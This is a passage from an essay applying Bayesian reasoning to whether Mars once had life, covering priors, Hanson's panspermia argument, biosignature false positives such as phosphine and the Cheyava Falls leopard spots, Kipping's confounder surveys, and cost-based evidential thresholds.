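Kipping cautions that the date of the common ancestor comes from recent work that may not hold up, and that conditions like Earth's could be rare. The ratio of 13 doesn't depend on a prior for the rate, but a person's final opinion still depends on how probable she thought a quick start was beforehand, which matters more than either caveat to anyone choosing a prior. Someone who gave a quick start even odds should now be at 93 percent, while someone who gave it one chance in a thousand should be at 1.3 percent.

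Brewer and colleagues show that Brewer's and Kipping's formulas are compatible and differ only in that Kipping counted the present date as evidence, while Brewer took it as already known. If life took 0.5 billion years to appear on Earth, as they assume, Brewer's formula makes this timing only about 3.3 times more probable under the best-fitting rate at which life arises than under a very low rate. A simplified version of Kipping's formula gives about 7.4, if life can arise at any time in the Sun's 10-billion-year main lifetime. They conclude that life's early start does not rule out its being rare.

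All this applies to Mars only to the extent that early Mars resembled early Earth. If the resemblance was close and life starts quickly under such conditions, Mars probably had life too. If life starts slowly, Mars probably had no life of its own. A person's prior for a separate origin of life on Mars is then close to her probability that life starts easily, and reasonable people can set that probability almost anywhere if Earth's history is their only evidence.

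### Hanson's argument from shared rocks

In 2026 the economist Robin Hanson argued for a high prior by a different route. Large amounts of rock have passed between Earth and Mars. Mars cooled first, which gave life more time to start there, and it had plenty of dry land while water covered the Earth. Hanson therefore thinks that life on Earth is nearly as likely to have begun on Mars as here, and that a reasonable prior for Martian life is above 10 percent.

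Hanson argues that with a prior that high, nobody should demand especially strong evidence. He lists the Viking experiments, the Allan Hills meteorite and the leopard spots, along with disputed signs of life in two other meteorites and a gas reported on the distant planet K2-18b. He thinks this evidence makes life beyond Earth more likely than not. He suspects that scientists resist the conclusion because whoever proved it would gain great status, and because they would have to revise other important beliefs. He found the meteorite evidence persuasive in a 2011 post, *Alien Life Info, But Not Status, Found*, and added a note in 2025 that he was still convinced.

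The argument does not require life to be common. We are here, so life must have started somewhere, even if it starts on only one planet in a trillion. Mars is one of the few candidates for where our life began. Planets around other stars are much less likely sources. Kipping estimates that an object from interstellar space hits Earth only about once every 200 million years, so nearly all such objects would have to carry life for one to have seeded Earth in time.

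We know rocks have travelled from Mars to Earth because we have found Martian meteorites here. We are less sure that microbes could have survived the trip. In *Mars, Panspermia, and the Origin of Life*, Kirschvink and Weiss cite magnetic studies of the Allan Hills meteorite to argue that life may move between planets naturally and often. Heat can erase a rock's magnetism, so old magnetism suggests that part of the rock stayed cool. But microbes would also have had to survive the impact that launched them and a long time in space, and then find somewhere on Earth to grow.

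Mars probably cooled before Earth, though its head start may have been short. Kipping estimates that Mars could have had oceans 4.5 billion years ago, about 0.1 billion years before Earth. If the common ancestor of all life on Earth lived 4.2 billion years ago, life had roughly 0.3 billion years to begin on Mars and reach Earth, compared with 0.2 billion years to begin on Earth.

How much this helps depends on how hard it is for life to start. Davies, in *Does Life's Rapid Appearance Imply a Martian Origin?*, found that the relative probability of a Martian origin rises sharply with the number of very improbable steps needed. In the simplest model, the chance of completing n such steps is proportional to the available time raised to the power n. If life had 1.5 times as long to start on Mars as on Earth, Mars would be 1.5 times as likely a birthplace with one such step, and about 58 times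 as likely with ten. Davies adds that the actual figure depends on what we assume about conditions on early Mars. According to Scientific American's *Maybe Mars Seeded Earth's Life, Maybe It Didn't*, the idea that young Mars was warmer and more hospitable is not very controversial, but nobody understands those conditions in much detail.

These comparisons also leave out the difficulty of the journey. Suppose the two planets were equally suitable, there was one hard step, and life on Mars had one chance in ten of reaching Earth in time and taking hold. Mars would then be 0.15 times as likely as Earth to be the birthplace, giving it a probability of 13 percent. If the chance of a successful journey were one in a hundred, the probability would fall to 1.5 percent. With ten hard steps and one chance in ten, it would rise to 85 percent. These chances of a successful journey are my assumptions,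 and nobody has measured the real ones. Hanson's 10 percent is a reasonable prior, but a person could accept his premises and choose a different one.

Someone can combine this route with the possibility that life starts easily. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that life starts on nearly every wet planet, in which case Mars would have had its own. She gives the other 70 percent to life being rare, and in that case a 13 percent chance that ours came from Mars. Her prior is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.13, or about 39 percent. Life could also have traveled from Earth to Mars, which would raise the figure a little.

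If life traveled between the planets, however, Mars and Earth would be only one example of life's origin. Spiegel and Turner calculated that an independent origin on Mars would make it much less probable that life is extremely rare, but they explicitly assumed that no life moved in either direction. If we found Martian microbes related to us, we would know that Mars had life but would learn little about the rest of the galaxy. Kipping and Wright would not call those microbes aliens, because they reserve that word for life with a separate origin. A person therefore has to decide whether her probability is for the claim that Mars once had life, whatever its origin, or for the stronger claim that life began twice in the solar system. Hanson's argument about shared rocks doesn't support the stronger claim.

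If life began on Mars, its early appearance on Earth would also be weaker evidence that life starts quickly, because life would have had longer to begin than Earth's record suggests. Kipping finds that the minimum ratio in favor of a quick start drops from 13 to 9.0, or to 10.5 if Earth stays habitable for longer.

Hanson's last step is the weakest. To get from 10 percent to better than even, the evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio of more than 9. Three independent findings with a ratio of 2.1 each would be enough. But chemistry can account for the labelled release result from Viking, and researchers have found lifeless explanations for the features of the Allan Hills meteorite, so neither now adds much. The gas on K2-18b would be evidence of life there, not on Mars. Hanson also lists only observations that looked promising, while a full calculation would include searches that found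 no signs of life. The case therefore depends mostly on the leopard spots, and nobody knows whether their likelihood ratio is 9 or 2. Hanson may be right that scientists have bad motives for doubt, but those motives don't affect how easily the spots could form without life.

### Two people at 50 percent

A probability of 50 percent can describe different states of mind. The essay *Two probabilities* distinguishes how often something is true across possible worlds from how strongly a person should believe it. It assigns a degree of belief of 50 percent to each of three claims: a coin will land heads, there is life on Mars, and the millionth digit of pi is odd. For the coin, this reflects a known frequency. The digit of pi is either definitely odd or definitely even, so the 50 percent reflects only ignorance.

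Several readers objected that ignorance does not automatically mean 50 percent. One asked for the probability of life in Mars's northern hemisphere, in its southern hemisphere, and anywhere on the planet. The author answered 50 percent to all three. These answers are consistent only if life in one hemisphere practically guarantees life in the other, an assumption the author accepted. Without such assumptions, someone who answers 50 percent to every yes-or-no question will contradict herself when a question divides into parts.

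Two astrobiologists who both give past life on Mars a probability of 50 percent should respond differently to news from other planets if they hold that number for different reasons. Suppose the first is confident that about half of all planets like early Mars produce life, as if she had surveyed a hundred and found it on fifty. The second doesn't know how often such planets produce life, but suspects that either nearly all of them do or almost none do. Kipping used a prior of the second kind, the Jeffreys prior, arguing that the laws of nature are unlikely to be tuned so that life succeeds about half the time.

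Suppose astronomers find life of independent origin on another planet like early Mars. The first astrobiologist should move from 50 percent to 50.5 percent, and the second to 75 percent. If astronomers instead established that ten such planets were all lifeless, the first would fall to 45 percent and the second to less than 5 percent. But evidence from Mars itself would move both from 50 percent to 91 percent if they agreed that its likelihood ratio was 10. It would therefore help if people who give a probability also said what would change their minds, since others can't infer this from the number alone.

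Surveys of many planets could eventually replace some of the guesswork about priors. Walker, Bains and colleagues (2017), in *Exoplanet Biosignatures*, argue that such surveys could narrow estimates of the prior probability of life whether or not they find any.

### One prior or a range

Since the available evidence fits many priors, a person might prefer to calculate with several instead of choosing one. Suppose she finds Hanson's argument partly persuasive and considers any prior from 5 to 30 percent reasonable. She also thinks the likelihood ratio for everything found on Mars is between 2 and 10. Her posterior then ranges from about 10 percent to about 81 percent, which includes both the astrobiologist's 0.6 and a figure as low as 0.2.

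A range of probabilities reflects what a person knows more honestly than a single number does, but it can leave her unable to act. If her range includes values above and below 40%, it doesn't determine whether she should pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Mars had life. A single number does, and she needs one, at least implicitly, whenever she has to choose. When she advises other people, the range is more useful because it shows them how much her answer depends on the prior.

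A person also has to set a lower limit on the range of probabilities she considers. Lacki considers a prior for intelligent life that spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude, down to the smallest probability that physics seems to allow. This prior puts the chance of intelligent aliens in the observable universe at about 1 in 10^122. No observation could overcome that, because hallucination or faked data would always be a more likely explanation. Lacki's alternative starts from uncertainty about how many separate conditions intelligence requires. It gives 18 percent, or between 1.4 and 47 percent under different assumptions. These figures are for intelligent aliens, not microbes, but they show how much can depend on the shape of a prior even when everyone is trying to be neutral.

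New evidence can at first widen the disagreement between people with different priors. In the table above, the most skeptical and most optimistic people start about 50 percentage points apart. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, they are 90 points apart. After five independent findings of that strength, the skeptic is at 99 percent and the optimist is above 99.99, so their original disagreement hardly matters. Hanson gives murder trials as an example of how evidence can overcome a very low prior. He estimates that about one death in a thousand is a murder and that a victim has about a thousand associates who might have done it. An accusation against any one of them therefore starts with a probability of about one in a million, yet courts still convict people.

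Evidence cannot bring people with different priors into agreement if one of them has a prior of exactly zero. Kipping and Wright call such a person a dogmatic experimenter and advise her not to bother with experiments, because she can't learn anything from them. Agreement also comes slowly when new evidence is scarce. For example, geologists may date life's early start on Earth more precisely, but they can't observe it a second time.

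Disagreement can also last because people assign different likelihood ratios to the same finding. Suppose two geologists both start at 50 percent. One thinks leopard spots are ten times more probable if Mars had life, and moves to 91 percent. The other thinks the spots are equally probable without life, and stays at 50 percent. If Perseverance found a second, independent mudstone with the same spots, the first geologist would move to 99 percent and the second would stay at 50 percent. More spotted rocks won't bring their estimates closer unless someone finds out how often such spots form without life.

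## What can be inferred when nobody knows how often lifeless processes leave the same signs?

The two geologists disagree about the probability that leopard spots form in Martian mud without life, which nobody has measured. That probability is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Learning that microbes readily make such spots gives us only the numerator. If lifeless chemistry makes them just as readily, the spots are not evidence of life.

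Medical researchers can measure the equivalent number for a blood test by giving it to people they know are healthy and counting the positive results. To do the same, an astrobiologist would need many planets, or at least many wet and muddy places, that she knew had always been lifeless, and nobody has these. Almost all mud on Earth contains microbes, so spotted rocks here can't show what mud does without life. The Moon is presumably lifeless, but it never had lakes. Astronomers have found thousands of planets around other stars, but they don't know whether any of them is lifeless.

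Vickers and colleagues argue that for most biosignatures nobody can responsibly estimate the probability that lifeless processes would leave the same sign. If pressed for a value, they would reply, "We just don't know; we haven't done the research." A person could choose 0.5 to be neutral, but she would have no reason to think the true value was near 0.5, and her posterior would describe only her own state of mind. If she instead allowed any value from 0 to 1, a prior of 10 percent would give a posterior anywhere from 10 to 100 percent, assuming that life always leaves the sign. The philosopher Kyle Stanford, whom they quote, grants that Bayesian methods promise to combine many kinds of evidence, but calls this "a promissory note when we have no way to responsibly determine likelihoods".

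### Explanations that nobody has thought of

Part of the missing probability comes from known processes, such as the release of sulfide gas by hot magma. Scientists can look for traces of these processes and exclude them one by one. The rest comes from what Stanford calls unconceived alternatives, explanations that nobody has thought of yet and that may be correct. Scientists can't exclude these in the same way because they don't know what traces to look for.

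The significance of excluding every known lifeless cause therefore depends on how thoroughly scientists have searched for such causes. Vickers and colleagues describe a spectrum of exploration. At one end, scientists have hardly begun to look for lifeless explanations of a sign, so knowing of none is uninformative. At the other, many teams have searched for decades without finding one, and life is close to being the only explanation left. The phrase "no known lifeless explanation" applies in both cases. *Community Report from the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* (2022) warns that any first claim to have detected life could easily be ambiguous.

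Research into lifeless processes that could imitate signs of life on Mars seems to be near its beginning. Vickers and colleagues quote a 2022 review by McMahon and Cosmidis, who found that astrobiologists had given such imitations "rather scant and unsystematic attention" and had mostly worked on identifying more signs that life can leave. Because researchers had found the known imitations haphazardly, McMahon and Cosmidis assumed that many others remained undiscovered.

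A dispute over rocks in Greenland shows how easily specialists can miss an explanation. In 2016 Nutman and colleagues reported 3.7-billion-year-old stromatolites, which are layered structures built by microbes. They compared the structures with known lifeless processes on four points, found that none fitted, and ruled out a lifeless origin. Two years later Allwood and colleagues proposed that the structures were ordinary rock layers that pressure had bent and chemical reactions had altered. One of Allwood's coauthors was Joel Hurowitz, who later led the Cheyava Falls study. Nutman's team has replied and may still be right, but it had not considered Allwood's explanation. Any geologist could visit the Greenland rocks and cut them open, while the Cheyava Falls team has had only one rover to examine its rock.

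### Oxygen and phosphine

Oxygen once looked like an excellent sign of life on distant planets, because photosynthesis supplies the oxygen in Earth's air and nobody knew how a lifeless planet could accumulate much of it. In the 2010s, according to Quanta Magazine's *Doubts Grow About the Biosignature Approach to Alien-Hunting*, Victoria Meadows and other researchers began to find ways this could happen. For example, light can break up carbon dioxide and release oxygen, and oxygen can also form from sulfur dioxide. Kipping and Wright add that astronomers at first expected oxygen to build up without life only outside the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star at which a planet could have liquid water on its surface, but have largely abandoned that view.

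Astronomers have responded by planning to measure the rest of the planet. In *Habitable Worlds Observatory (HWO)*, Arney, Parenteau and colleagues (2026) set out what a proposed NASA space telescope would need to detect. If it found oxygen but no methane on a planet orbiting a sun-like star, astronomers would need to learn about the other gases, the total pressure, and the surface and climate to rule out the main lifeless source of oxygen. Carbon monoxide would be a warning, since it forms along with oxygen when light splits carbon dioxide. These measurements are a good way to rule out lifeless sources that someone has already worked out, but they can't rule out those nobody has thought of.

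Oxygen and methane together are a stronger sign. Methane lasts only about ten years in Earth's air, so something must keep replacing it. In 2024 Quanta reported that nobody had found an explanation for the pair that didn't involve life. Sarah Rugheimer, who was looking for one, said she would still open "very expensive champagne" if astronomers saw both gases with water and carbon dioxide. But the two gases might come from separate bodies that a telescope can't tell apart. Kipping and Wright describe a lifeless planet with oxygen in its air and a methane-rich moon like Saturn's Titan. From many light-years away, they would look like one point of light, and its spectrum would show both gases.

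Phosphine, a compound of phosphorus and hydrogen, went through the same change much faster. In 2020 Sousa-Silva and colleagues proposed it as a biosignature with "no known abiotic false positives on terrestrial planets". The same year, astronomers reported detecting it on Venus, in amounts that known lifeless chemistry seemed unable to produce. By 2021 other researchers had suggested that volcanoes could release phosphorus compounds that turn into phosphine in the atmosphere, and researchers proposed further lifeless routes in 2022 and 2024.

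Scientists still disagree about nearly every part of the Venus case. According to Quanta, they could not agree in 2024 on whether the planet has phosphine at all. Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne (2025), in *Life on the Edge*, think follow-up observations seem to support the detection. They cite a 2024 study that ruled out many lifeless sources, and conclude that few plausible ones remain, if any. The newly proposed routes may therefore be too weak to explain the signal, and nobody has shown that any of them operates on Venus.

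A possible lifeless source of phosphine can weaken the evidence for life even if it didn't produce the phosphine that was detected. Suppose someone had a 1 percent prior for life on Venus, and thought phosphine was certain to be present if there was life and had a 1 percent chance of being present if there wasn't. Detecting it would raise her probability of life to about 50 percent. If she then read that volcanoes might produce phosphine, and raised the chance of finding it without life to 20 percent, her probability of life would fall to about 5 percent, although nothing new had been observed on Venus.

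Like the failed claims about Mars, these two histories are selected examples, so they can't show what share of biosignatures will eventually lose that status. But the phosphine case suggests that we should expect new explanations after an announcement, because few chemists had reason to look for lifeless sources of phosphine on rocky planets until a team reported finding the gas on one. The lack of a lifeless explanation on the day of an announcement is therefore weak evidence of life, and it gets stronger with each year that motivated critics fail to find one.

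### When a failed search is good evidence

The best reply to the worry about unconceived alternatives is the "no alternatives" argument, which Vickers and colleagues take from a 2015 paper by Dawid and others. If scientists have exhausted the possible lifeless explanations and none works, the probability of the sign without life is zero. Bayes' rule then gives life a posterior probability of 1 for any prior above zero. Even Stanford accepts that scientists are often right to think they have exhausted the plausible explanations. For example, we don't doubt that people made stone arrowheads just because some unknown kind of erosion might have made them.

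The argument is stronger the more likely the search was to find a lifeless cause if one existed. Suppose a chemist starts out 80 percent confident that a sign has an undiscovered lifeless cause. If a thorough search would find such a cause nine times out of ten, and it finds nothing, her confidence should fall to about 29 percent. It should fall only to about 78 percent if the search would succeed just one time in ten. But it is hard for her to know how thorough her search was. Vickers and colleagues point out that nobody can say when a list of possible causes is half complete, and that the missing half might contain several good explanations or none.

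Lifeless explanations are easier to investigate when the question is narrow. There is no obvious limit to what could make spots like those at Cheyava Falls in mud. But chemists can test what could turn sulfate into sulfide in cool, wet mud, because that is a single reaction and they can vary the temperature, acidity and minerals. Most of the strength of the Cheyava Falls evidence comes from its iron sulfide, so the "no alternatives" argument could become fairly strong there even if nobody ever lists every process that makes spots. It is not strong yet, because the sulfide could also have come from elsewhere in the crater.

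Gillen, in *Ascertaining the Uncertainty in Astrobiology*, requires researchers only to have "reasonably" explored and excluded the lifeless causes of a biosignature, so there may be causes they haven't considered. Kipping and Wright calculate how much such causes limit the odds on life. If scientists are certain that no known lifeless process explains what they have found, the cause must be either life or an undiscovered lifeless process. For the odds on life to reach 10 to 1, the probability of an undiscovered process has to be below 1/11, or about 9 percent. If it is 20 percent, the odds cannot exceed 4 to 1, however good the instruments are. Anyone who claims to have found life is therefore implicitly claiming to understand lifeless processes well enough to keep this probability low.

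### A strong prior or an unmistakable sign

Foote, Sinhadc and colleagues (2022), in *False positives and the challenge of testing the alien hypothesis*, conclude that high confidence in a detection requires either a strong prior for life in that particular environment or a sign that is not susceptible to false positives. They note that many leading candidate signs are susceptible to them. They want researchers to develop better signs from theories of what defines life, and to test those theories in experiments on how life begins.

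The two options are extremes, with a range of cases between them. If life always leaves a certain sign and lifeless processes leave it once in a thousand cases, finding that sign raises a prior of 10 percent to 99 percent, a prior of one in a thousand to 50 percent, and a prior of one in a million to only 0.1 percent. A sign with some false positives can therefore still make life very likely, as long as they are much rarer than life is thought to be.

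A few signs would convince almost anyone. Arthur and colleagues mention a herd of elephants on Mars and a radio signal that spells out the first hundred binary digits of pi. But most life doesn't produce such signs. A search for that radio signal would have missed all life on Earth until the twentieth century. Some chemists propose looking for molecules that are both abundant and too complex to form without life. This requires a mass spectrometer, which can't be used on a distant planet through a telescope but could be used in a laboratory on the core from Cheyava Falls. The complexity threshold still depends on what lifeless chemistry can produce, so not knowing how often lifeless processes leave the same signs remains a problem, though a smaller one.

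The alternative is a strong prior. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, objects to this because experimenters who expect a result tend to find it. That is a fair objection to a prior that someone adopts just to reach a conclusion, but it has less force when the prior has independent support, such as Hanson's argument that rocks could have carried life between Mars and Earth. Even so, a prior of 10 or even 40 percent is not strong enough to support a conclusion by itself.

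### Twenty-five planets out of twenty-five

Kipping asks what a survey could establish if astronomers admitted that they knew neither how common life is nor how common its imitations are. In his model, f is the share of planets on which life has produced the sign, and C is the chance that a lifeless process, or confounder, produces it on any given planet. He assumes perfect instruments, so a planet shows no sign only if neither life nor a confounder has made one. The chance of that is (1 − f)(1 − C), and the chance of a positive result is therefore

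1 − (1 − f)(1 − C)

For example, 44 percent of planets should show the sign whether f is 0.2 and C is 0.3 or f is 0.3 and C is 0.2. Life and confounders enter the formula in the same way, so counting positive results cannot show how much is due to each.

Astronomers can still compare the hypothesis that f is zero, so that confounders made every sign, with the hypothesis that f is above zero. Kipping first uses a uniform prior, which treats every value of f and C between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaging over those values gives a Bayes factor, which is a likelihood ratio used when some quantities are unknown. If a single planet shows the sign, the Bayes factor is 1.5 in favor of life, because the average chance of a positive result is 3/4 if f can take any value and 1/2 if f is zero.

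Examining more planets raises the Bayes factor very slowly. If every planet shows the sign, the second adds 1/3, the third 1/4, and the twenty-fifth only 1/26. The Habitable Worlds Observatory might examine about 25 planets. If it found the sign on all of them, which is the best possible result, the Bayes factor would be about 3.9. That would raise a prior of 10 percent to 30 percent. To reach 10, the usual threshold for "strong" evidence, astronomers would need 12,366 planets, all showing the sign.

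Each further positive result adds less than the one before because it also makes a high value of C more believable. After 25 positives in a row, a person should suspect that something, possibly ordinary chemistry, produces this sign nearly everywhere. Negative results don't have this ambiguity, because a planet without the sign has neither life that makes it nor a confounder. Nine such planets in a row are enough for a factor of 10 against life.

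The Jeffreys prior, which favors values near 0 and near 1, gives more weight to the possibility that lifeless planets almost always show the sign, and this raises the number of positives required to about 44 trillion. Kipping also constructs a prior under which every possible count of positives is equally likely beforehand, which raises the number to about 67 trillion.

These figures also depend on the prior for f. Under Kipping's formula with uniform priors, any result below 16 positives out of 25 is evidence against life, because a uniform prior for f implies that life is expected to have left its sign on half of all planets. Someone who thought life was rare would not be surprised to see it only a few times, and shouldn't treat a handful of positives as evidence against it.

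Not knowing C weakens the evidence more than a high C does. If astronomers knew that exactly half of all lifeless planets showed the sign, five positives out of five would be strong evidence. Even if they knew that C was 0.9, 34 out of 34 would be enough.

### One rock

Mars is a single planet, and the question about it is simpler than Kipping's. Suppose a person has no idea how often lifeless mud develops leopard spots, so she gives C a uniform prior, and suppose that life, if present, would always have left them. The probability of the spots is then 1 if Mars had life and 1/2, the average of C, if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 2, and a prior of 10 percent becomes 18 percent. (The figure is higher than Kipping's 1.5 for one planet because his hypothesis of life also includes the possibility that f is small.)

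Assuming that life always leaves the sign favors the case for life. If microbes left spots in only one mudstone out of five, and chemistry could still make them in the others, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2 and the probability of life would rise from 10 percent to 12 percent.

Finding more spotted mudstones might help a lot or not at all, depending on how independent they are. If each were a separate trial, with the same unknown chance of developing spots without life, and if life would have spotted every one, then n spotted mudstones would give a ratio of n + 1. Nine would be strong evidence. But mudstones from the same river valley share their mud, their water and much of their later history. If whatever spotted one was bound to spot them all, a hundred would be no stronger evidence than one, and the ratio would stay at 2. A spotted mudstone in a crater on the other side of Mars would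 be stronger evidence than several more from Jezero. A single mudstone without spots, in a place where Martian microbes should have thrived, would show that life does not always leave the sign.

### Comparing two groups

Kipping proposes dividing the targets into two groups in which confounders are equally common but life is not. A confounder that acts equally on both groups can't easily explain why one has many more positives than the other. Suppose astronomers observe 12 planets in each group and find the sign on all of one group and none of the other. With uniform priors, his formulas then give a Bayes factor of about 33,000 in favor of life. The survey described earlier, whose Bayes factor could never exceed 3.9, had 25 planets and 24 positives, while this one has 24 planets and 12 positives.

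Most results would be less clear. With 12 planets in each group, there are 13 × 13 = 169 possible pairs of counts. Kipping finds that 40 of them, or 24 percent, would be strong evidence for life and 21 would be strong evidence against it. The other 108 would not be strong evidence either way. Strong evidence for life generally requires at least seven more positives in one group than in the other. With 76 planets in total, at least half of the possible results would strongly favor life. These shares are not chances of success, because some pairs of counts are much more likely than others. If life is equally common in both groups, or absent from both, dividing the planets into groups doesn't help.

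Kipping acknowledges a serious practical difficulty with this method. Astronomers have to choose the groups by a physical difference that affects life, and that difference will probably affect chemistry too. For example, planets too hot for life would make a poor comparison group for planets like Earth, because their atmospheres are different. He tentatively suggests comparing planets that are alone in their star's habitable zone with planets that share it with a neighbor. If life can travel between neighbors, it should be more common on the planets that have them, while the chemistry should be about the same in both groups. But nobody knows whether life does travel this way, or whether enough planets with such neighbors are close to us.

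A Martian version would compare two sets of mudstones with the same minerals, organic carbon, exposure to water and history of heating, but different chances of having contained microbes. The second set couldn't come from dry ground, because the lifeless reactions that might make leopard spots also need water. Age is a more promising difference, because some Martian rocks may, as Michael Tice suggested, predate any life. If the spots were common in younger mudstones and absent from otherwise identical ones that formed before life could have begun, the pattern would be hard to explain by chemistry alone. But nobody knows when life could have begun, and the Martian surface changed chemically over the same period, so the rate at which lifeless reactions make spots may have changed too. A rover that can drill a few dozen rocks in one region is also unlikely to find two matched sets.

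### Is anyone really that ignorant?

One could object that nobody's beliefs about C match a uniform prior. Geochemists have measured how fast many reactions go, field geologists have examined spotted rocks on Earth, and none of them would take seriously the idea that 99.99 percent of lifeless muds develop leopard spots. Arthur and colleagues argue more generally that we know very little about what alien life must do, but lifeless planets obey known physics, so researchers can, with great difficulty, estimate the false-positive rate from models and simulations.

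Kipping tests a version of the objection by capping C at some value below 1 and treating all values up to the cap as equally likely. The cap makes an enormous difference to a survey of many planets. It makes very little difference to the ratio for a single rock, which depends only on the average of C:

| Range of possible confounder rates | Planets needed for a factor of 10, if all are positive | Likelihood ratio from one rock, if life always leaves the sign |
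|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 12,366 | 2.0 |
| 0 to 0.99 | 83 | 2.0 |
| 0 to 0.9 | 14 | 2.2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 3 | 4.0 |

Kipping resists the cap because any exact value is hard to justify and the answer is very sensitive to it. Raising the cap from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises the number of planets required from 461 to 2,165, and he can't imagine how anyone would argue for one value over the other. He is right, but this matters only if no lower cap can be defended. A geochemist who could defend a cap of 0.9 would need just 14 planets. His objection therefore seems right for requirements in the thousands and trillions of planets, which come almost entirely from the possibility that lifeless planets nearly always show the sign.

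The objection makes less difference for Mars. Excluding extreme values of C leaves the ratio for one rock close to 2. To raise the ratio to 10, the average of C must fall to 0.1, which requires positive evidence that lifeless mud seldom develops these spots. The fact that many Martian rocks have no spots isn't enough. It shows that nothing makes spots everywhere, but that limits life and chemistry equally.

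Laboratory experiments could provide evidence about C, the chance that lifeless mud develops spots, because we know a sterile tank is lifeless. Suppose researchers mixed several muds like those in Jezero, with rusty iron, sulfate and organic carbon but no microbes, and waited. Starting from a uniform prior, if all n muds stayed free of spots, the average of C would fall to 1/(n + 2), which is 0.1 for eight muds. The likelihood ratio for the Martian rock would then be 10, and the person who started with a 10 percent belief in past life would be at 53 percent instead of 18. If one of the eight muds developed spots, the ratio would be 5.

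The calculation assumes that the tanks are a fair sample of conditions on early Mars. Unconceived alternatives threaten that assumption, because researchers would choose the ingredients and might have no reason to include the mineral that matters. The tanks would also run for years, while the mud in Jezero may have had millions of years. Eight tanks that differed only slightly would be closer to one trial than eight. Varied experiments, designed by people trying to make spots without life, would be more informative than many repetitions.

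Knowing where a sign formed can also lower the confounder rate. Arthur and colleagues point out that liquid water is poor evidence of life on a planet in its star's habitable zone, but much better evidence on a planet that would otherwise be frozen, where something must be keeping it warm. Sulfide is likewise stronger evidence of life in mudstone that stayed cool, where fewer lifeless processes could have made it. Better evidence about how hot the Cheyava Falls mudstone became would therefore change the likelihood ratio even if nobody found another spot.

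A uniform prior could also be too favorable to life. Kipping and Wright warned against using one for unknown processes, because such processes may cause apparent signs of life very often, and the calculated evidence would then be far too strong. If the average of C were 0.8, the ratio for one rock would be 1.25. The ratio of 2 for the leopard spots depends on one way of representing ignorance, so it is not a cautious minimum. A geochemist who knows how iron and sulfur behave in cool mud should replace it with her own number and explain what it is based on.

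## How do the costs of being wrong set the amount of evidence required?

Two geochemists could agree that past life on Mars is 90 percent probable and still disagree about whether to accept the hypothesis, because one thinks a mistake would do more harm than the other does. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. If people can say how bad each kind of error would be, a short calculation gives them an evidential threshold, which is the amount of evidence they should require before accepting the hypothesis.

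### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that Mars once had life. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (accepting the claim when it is false) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (failing to accept it when it is true). Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

Someone who accepts the claim is wrong with probability 1 − p, so her expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If she does not accept it, she is wrong with probability p, and her expected cost is p × C_FN. Accepting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to

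p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, she should accept any claim with a probability above 50 percent. If a false positive is 99 times worse than a false negative, the threshold is 99 percent. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so nobody has to estimate the harm of a retraction in dollars.

Being right has value too. *The scope of inductive risk* (Magnus 2021) lists four quantities: the value of believing a claim if it is true, the cost of believing it if it is false, the cost of not believing it if it is true, and the value of not believing it if it is false. The formula can include all four if each cost is a difference, so that C_FN is how much worse it is to miss a true claim than to accept it. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel 2019) points out that failing to diagnose even a terrible disease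 may be little worse than diagnosing it if there is no effective treatment.

The amount of evidence a person needs also depends on her prior. In odds form, her threshold is C_FP / C_FN. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio she needs is this cost ratio multiplied by her prior odds against the claim. With a prior of 10 percent, the odds against are 9 to 1, so a cost ratio of 99 requires a likelihood ratio of 99 × 9 = 891. With a prior of 0.1 percent, the same cost ratio requires a likelihood ratio of about 98,900.

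| How much worse a false positive is | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed, 50% prior | Likelihood ratio needed, 10% prior | Likelihood ratio needed, 0.1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 1 | 9 | 999 |
| 9 times | 90% | 9 | 81 | 8,991 |
| 99 times | 99% | 99 | 891 | 98,901 |

The likelihood ratio a person requires is the prior odds against the claim multiplied by the cost ratio, so an outsider who knows only the required ratio can't work out the prior or the costs. Someone with a prior of 10 percent and a cost ratio of 99 needs a likelihood ratio of 891, and so does someone with a prior of 1 percent and a cost ratio of 9. A referee who says only that the evidence for life is too weak may find life on Mars improbable or may be worried about a retraction, and the author can't tell which. A good argument that life starts easily should sway the referee only in the first case.

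The astrobiologist who gives past life a probability of 0.6 has odds of 1.5 to 1 in favor. With a cost ratio of 99, she needs further evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 66 before she should accept the claim.

### The option of waiting

Besides accepting or rejecting a claim, scientists can usually keep the question open and pay for a better test. Rejecting the claim then means treating the question as closed and no longer looking for evidence.

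Suppose a false positive costs 99, a false negative costs 1, and waiting for a decisive test costs 0.5. If p is the probability that the claim is true, the expected cost of accepting it now is 99 × (1 − p), and the expected cost of rejecting it now is p. Waiting costs 0.5 whatever p is, because the test will give the right answer. Accepting has the lowest expected cost when p is above about 99.5 percent, rejecting does when p is below 50 percent, and waiting does in between.

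At a probability of 0.6, the astrobiologist's expected cost would be 39.6 if she accepted, 0.6 if she rejected and 0.5 if she waited, so she should wait. Before she read about the mudstones, her probability was 0.4, and rejecting would have had a slightly lower expected cost than waiting. Evidence can therefore be strong enough to justify a test even when it is far too weak to justify acceptance.

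The option of waiting also raises the threshold for acceptance, here from 99 to 99.5 percent, because she can now avoid a mistake at a small cost. If waiting cost only 0.1, she should wait whenever her probability is between 10 and 99.9 percent. If it cost 0.99 or more, she should never wait.

These results depend on the test being decisive. If it never missed life but wrongly reported it one time in a hundred, waiting would be worthwhile only for someone whose probability was above about 75 percent, so the astrobiologist at 0.6 should no longer wait. Waiting for the core from Cheyava Falls would mean paying for a mission to fetch it and probably a delay of at least a decade.

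### Error rates and cutoffs

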